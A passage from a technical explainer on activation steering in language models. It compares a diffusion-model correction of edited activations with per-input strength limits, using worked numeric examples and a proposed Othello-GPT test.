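| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 95% |

The correction removes almost all movement in directions where natural activations barely vary, such as the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' example. It is therefore a promising safeguard against hidden pathways that depend on such directions.

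The correction would be less effective against an edit that goes too far in a direction where activations naturally vary widely. With s = 3, an edit to y = 30 is ten standard deviations from the average, and the correction would bring it back only to about 28.5. This is only a rough guide, because real activations are not Gaussian and a trained diffusion model may behave unpredictably so far from its training data.

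In the two-dimensional example, the edit from (−1, −1) to (1, −1) ends halfway between white and black. The correction returns the activation to the line of natural activations, but random noise determines its position along that line, so the result is equally likely to represent a black piece or a white one.

If t is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the corrected activation after the edit to (1, 1) still represents a black piece about 99% of the time. A perfect correction therefore preserves an edit that was already natural, but it can't recover the colour the researchers intended when the edit was ambiguous.

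### Whether better text supports a causal claim

The researchers tested the correction on vectors for positive sentiment, 500 autoencoder features and three personas. A language model scored each output for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the intended concept. At equal concept strength, corrected edits generally produced more fluent text than uncorrected ones. The gains were greatest when the vector was at least as long as a typical activation, and they grew when the researchers used more computation to train the diffusion model.

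For one persona, text from corrected edits with a scale of 3 was as fluent as text from uncorrected edits with a scale of 2. The correction probably weakens the edit somewhat, as the calculation above suggests. But that can't be its only effect, because the corrected text expressed the persona more strongly than equally fluent uncorrected text. The results are good evidence that departures from natural activations cause some of the damage from strong vectors.

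They are much weaker evidence that an edit works through the model's normal computation. A hidden pathway can produce fluent text, so fluency scores would not detect it. The pathway could remain active after the correction if it responds to an unusual combination that the diffusion model does not recognise as unnatural.

The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately, so it could make an activation look natural on its own while leaving it inconsistent with the unedited earlier positions.

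Another limitation is that the diffusion model is unconditional, meaning it receives no information about the prompt or the intended edit. Mixing in noise removes some detail, and the plausible detail that the model puts in its place may undo the edit or change an unrelated feature. The researchers suggest also giving the model the original activation, which might preserve more detail.

When applied to unedited activations, the correction alone increased Llama 8B's loss on ordinary text by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for autoencoder reconstructions. The small average increase is reassuring, but a model can predict ordinary text well even if the correction has changed a feature that matters in a particular experiment.

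A board game would provide a stricter test. Researchers could train a diffusion model on Othello-GPT's activations, edit one disc, and correct the result several times with different noise. After each correction, they could use probes to check that the disc kept its new colour and the other 63 squares were unchanged. If the network then predicted the right moves for the edited board, the edit's effect would not depend on whatever departures the correction had removed.

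If the predictions returned to those for the original board, researchers could use the probes to help explain why. If the disc had also returned to its original colour, the correction would have undone the edit. If the disc had kept its new colour, the original effect probably depended on some other part of the edit, possibly a hidden pathway. Projection onto a convex hull has the same ambiguity unless researchers check what the projected activation represents.

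### Limiting the strength instead

Researchers can also keep an edit close to natural activations by making it smaller. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a separate strength for each activation. They collect natural activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and reduce them to the directions of greatest variation. They then find the largest strength α for which

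d(x + αv) ≤ d₉₅

where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the target activations in the reduced space, and 95% of these activations lie within d₉₅.

For example, suppose the target activations have average (3, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so that d₉₅ is about 2.45. The steering vector is (6, 0). If the activation starts at (−3, 1), the method sets α = 1.37, which moves it to (5.24, 1). If it starts at (−3, 3), no strength brings it within the limit, so the method moves it to the closest point it can reach, (3, 3).

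The method therefore often moves an activation past the average of the target distribution, to its far edge. That is reasonable for controlling a model's behaviour as strongly as possible, but a more typical value, such as α = 1 in this example, would be better for testing what the model represents.

On tasks with a single-token answer, the method had the highest average score across seven datasets in five of the six models. It usually did better than vectors with a fixed strength. But MERA, which adjusts strength according to a probe's predicted error, came close and did better in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the advantage may therefore come from adapting the strength to each input, rather than from staying within the natural distribution.

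*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also includes a check on whether the starting activation is suitable for editing. The method weakens the edit when this activation is unlike a reference set, and makes no edit when it is more unusual than every example in the set. In an experiment on world representations, researchers could similarly exclude inputs unlike those they used to find the vector, but they should report how many they excluded.

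Limiting the strength makes an edit easier to interpret than the diffusion correction does, because the activation still changes only by αv. The other features keep their values unless they overlap with v. However, Vogels and colleagues check the distance only in the directions of greatest natural variation, so any part of v outside those directions does not count towards the limit, although a hidden pathway could respond to it. Measuring the size of that part would show how serious the omission is for a particular edit.
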